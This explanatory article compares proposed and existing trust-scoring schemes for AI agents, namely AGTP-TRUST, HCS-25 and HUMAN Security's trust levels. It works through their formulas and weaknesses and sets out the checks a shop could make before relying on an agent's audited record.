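Hood compares score providers to credit bureaus, and the AGTP-TRUST draft invites the bureaus themselves (Experian, Equifax and TransUnion) to rate agents, along with any new companies that want to. Each provider would gather evidence, such as logs of an agent's actions and reports from other agents, and apply its own formula. It would then publish a signed and dated score, and the receiver would decide which providers to believe.

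Hood treats the formula as intellectual property that providers compete on, but the draft also advises them to publish a description of their algorithm and its weights. A provider that fully followed this advice would disclose much of what the draft lets it keep private.

Competition between score providers could improve the scores if receivers compared them with later failures and dropped the providers that predicted badly. Using several providers also offers some protection if an attacker takes over one of them, since the attacker can then sign any score. But a supplier whose agent has scores of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.87 has an incentive to show only the 0.87, so the receiver should choose the provider and ask for that provider's score.

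The draft does not yet support this kind of market. It allows a score to be sent only inside the agent's identity document, which the issuing authority signs. Hood has postponed both the separate format that an independent bureau would need and a method for combining scores from several issuers.

A receiver can't check the composite score even with the optional breakdown. In Hood's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation (evidence about the software it runs), 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance. The average is 0.825, but the composite score is 0.78, and nothing in the example explains the difference. The shop also couldn't tell from any of the components how the agent handles refunds.

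### A score anyone can recompute

*HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft standard from Hashgraph Online (HOL), takes the opposite approach and publishes every input and weight. Small programs called adapters convert each input to a scale from 0 to 100, and the total score is the weighted average of these values. Each record includes the update time and the settings version so anyone can repeat the calculation.

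HOL's sample record has a total of 87.4. With the default weights, its parts are:

| Component | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.7 | 1 |
| Credibility, from marketplace feedback | 73.1 | 1 |
| Output checks: quality | 92.3 | 1 |
| Output checks: coverage | 85 | 1 |
| Simple arithmetic test | 86 | 0.5 |

The weighted values add up to 393.1, and dividing by the total weight of 4.5 gives the published score of 87.4. This works only if quality and coverage each get a weight of 1, although HOL lists a single weight of 1 for output checks as a whole. Averaging quality and coverage into one value first would give 87.0. The difference is small, and readers can find it only because the formula is public.

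Recomputing the score also shows a more serious weakness. If the quality of the agent's checked outputs fell to zero, its total would still be 66.8, because the average doesn't require a minimum score on any component.

The default weights would not suit the shop. Where it applies, a model's win rate in head-to-head comparisons has a weight of 6, while checks on real outputs have a weight of 1. Another adapter, with a weight of 2, rates the model by its size, measured in parameters. Win rates and parameter counts are easy to publish, but the best evidence about refunds is in the shop's private records, so an open method may favour public evidence even when it is less relevant.

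Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the inputs may still be false. One adapter uses feedback from the ERC-8004 registries, where Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers as part of apparently coordinated groups. HOL says the value of output checks depends entirely on how independent the checking company is and how good its methods are.

Two HCS-25 scores may not be comparable either, because HOL's *HCS-25 (Appendix): Adapter Catalog (Informative)* lets each implementer choose adapters and weights. According to *HCS-25*, HOL is still assembling the catalogues of inputs and adapters.

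### One company's ratings of other companies' agents

HUMAN Security already rates agents that other companies make, for the websites those agents visit. HUMAN Security's *About Agent Trust Levels* gives the criteria as evidence of abuse, cryptographic identity, the risk of impersonation, consistency of behaviour and "discoverability patterns". The levels work roughly as follows:

| Level | Which agents receive it |
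|---|---|
| High | Those that prove their identity with a cryptographic key on each request; sometimes those with a strong record of good conduct |
| Medium | All agents by default, including those that declare their identity without cryptographic proof |
| Low | Those that are unverified, easy to impersonate, linked to past abuse, little used or discontinued |

Impersonation is a real problem for websites. Guhathakurta reports that 5.7% of the traffic presenting itself as an AI crawler or scraper was spoofed.

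HUMAN Security's *Manage AI agent permissions* explains that HUMAN's default permissions also depend on an agent's usual activities. A website's own settings for activities such as logging in or buying stay in force even if HUMAN later changes its defaults. If the shop lets a high-rated agent buy goods and HUMAN later downgrades it to low because of abuse, the agent can keep buying until someone at the shop changes the setting. The shop should therefore review its settings whenever an agent's level falls.

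Bhatia and Neuman's objection only partly applies here. The shop does receive a letter (H, M or L) without the evidence behind it. But HUMAN rates how agents behave towards websites, and websites use the rating to judge the same thing, so the rating is used in much the same setting as the one it was made in. The shop can also watch what the agent does on its own site.

The level doesn't show whether a shopping agent buys what its user wanted, and an agent can be rated low just because few people use it. The page on permissions describes the level only in terms of verification and impersonation, so a manager who read only that page would not learn that abuse affects the level.

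### What a receiver should check

Hood requires four checks before anyone uses a score to decide what an agent may do. The signature must be valid, the value must lie between 0 and 1, the score must be recent enough for the action, and the receiver must recognise the issuer. A score earned entirely on order lookups could pass all four checks and still be a poor reason to let the agent issue refunds.

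Suppose the shop is considering an outside firm's agent that assesses photographs of damaged goods. The firm supplies a signed statement about the agent's record (the details are illustrative):

| Check | What the statement says | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | An audit company signed it | Verify the signature and ask who paid for the audit |
| Date | Issued today, last claim checked on 30 November | Judge the age of the evidence as well as the statement |
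| Scope | Damage claims up to $100 for kitchenware | Ignore it for furniture and for larger claims |
| Agent version | Version 4.2 | Confirm that the same version will handle the shop's claims |
| Evidence | 9 of 300 randomly chosen claims wrong | Ask what counted as wrong and inspect a few cases |
| Disputes | The auditor answers challenges within ten days | Find out who may challenge a result and what happens next |

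The observed error rate is 3%, with an upper bound of about 5%. That is good enough for a supervised trial, but the shop should still check the first few dozen claims itself, because its customers and the fraud it faces may differ from those in the audit.

Outsiders can't easily check an agent's version. *ANS v2* (2026), another Internet-Draft, would put a version number in each agent's name, alongside a permanent internet domain. A receiver could then notice when the version in the name differed from the one audited, provided the firm updated the number whenever it changed the agent.

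There should be a way to dispute a record, because it can be wrong by accident or on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a customer of one agent might falsely report failures to damage a competitor's reputation. In their scheme, an agent puts down a deposit before it starts work, and anyone who challenges the result must put down the same amount. A panel of human experts or AI agents settles cases that software can't. This process would be excessive for a $40 refund, where a named contact and a deadline should be enough.

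US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and a score provider should likewise tell an agent's supplier which cases counted against the agent. If the provider then corrects the score, it should notify everyone who received the old one. Otherwise a shop might keep rejecting the agent because of an error the provider has already fixed.
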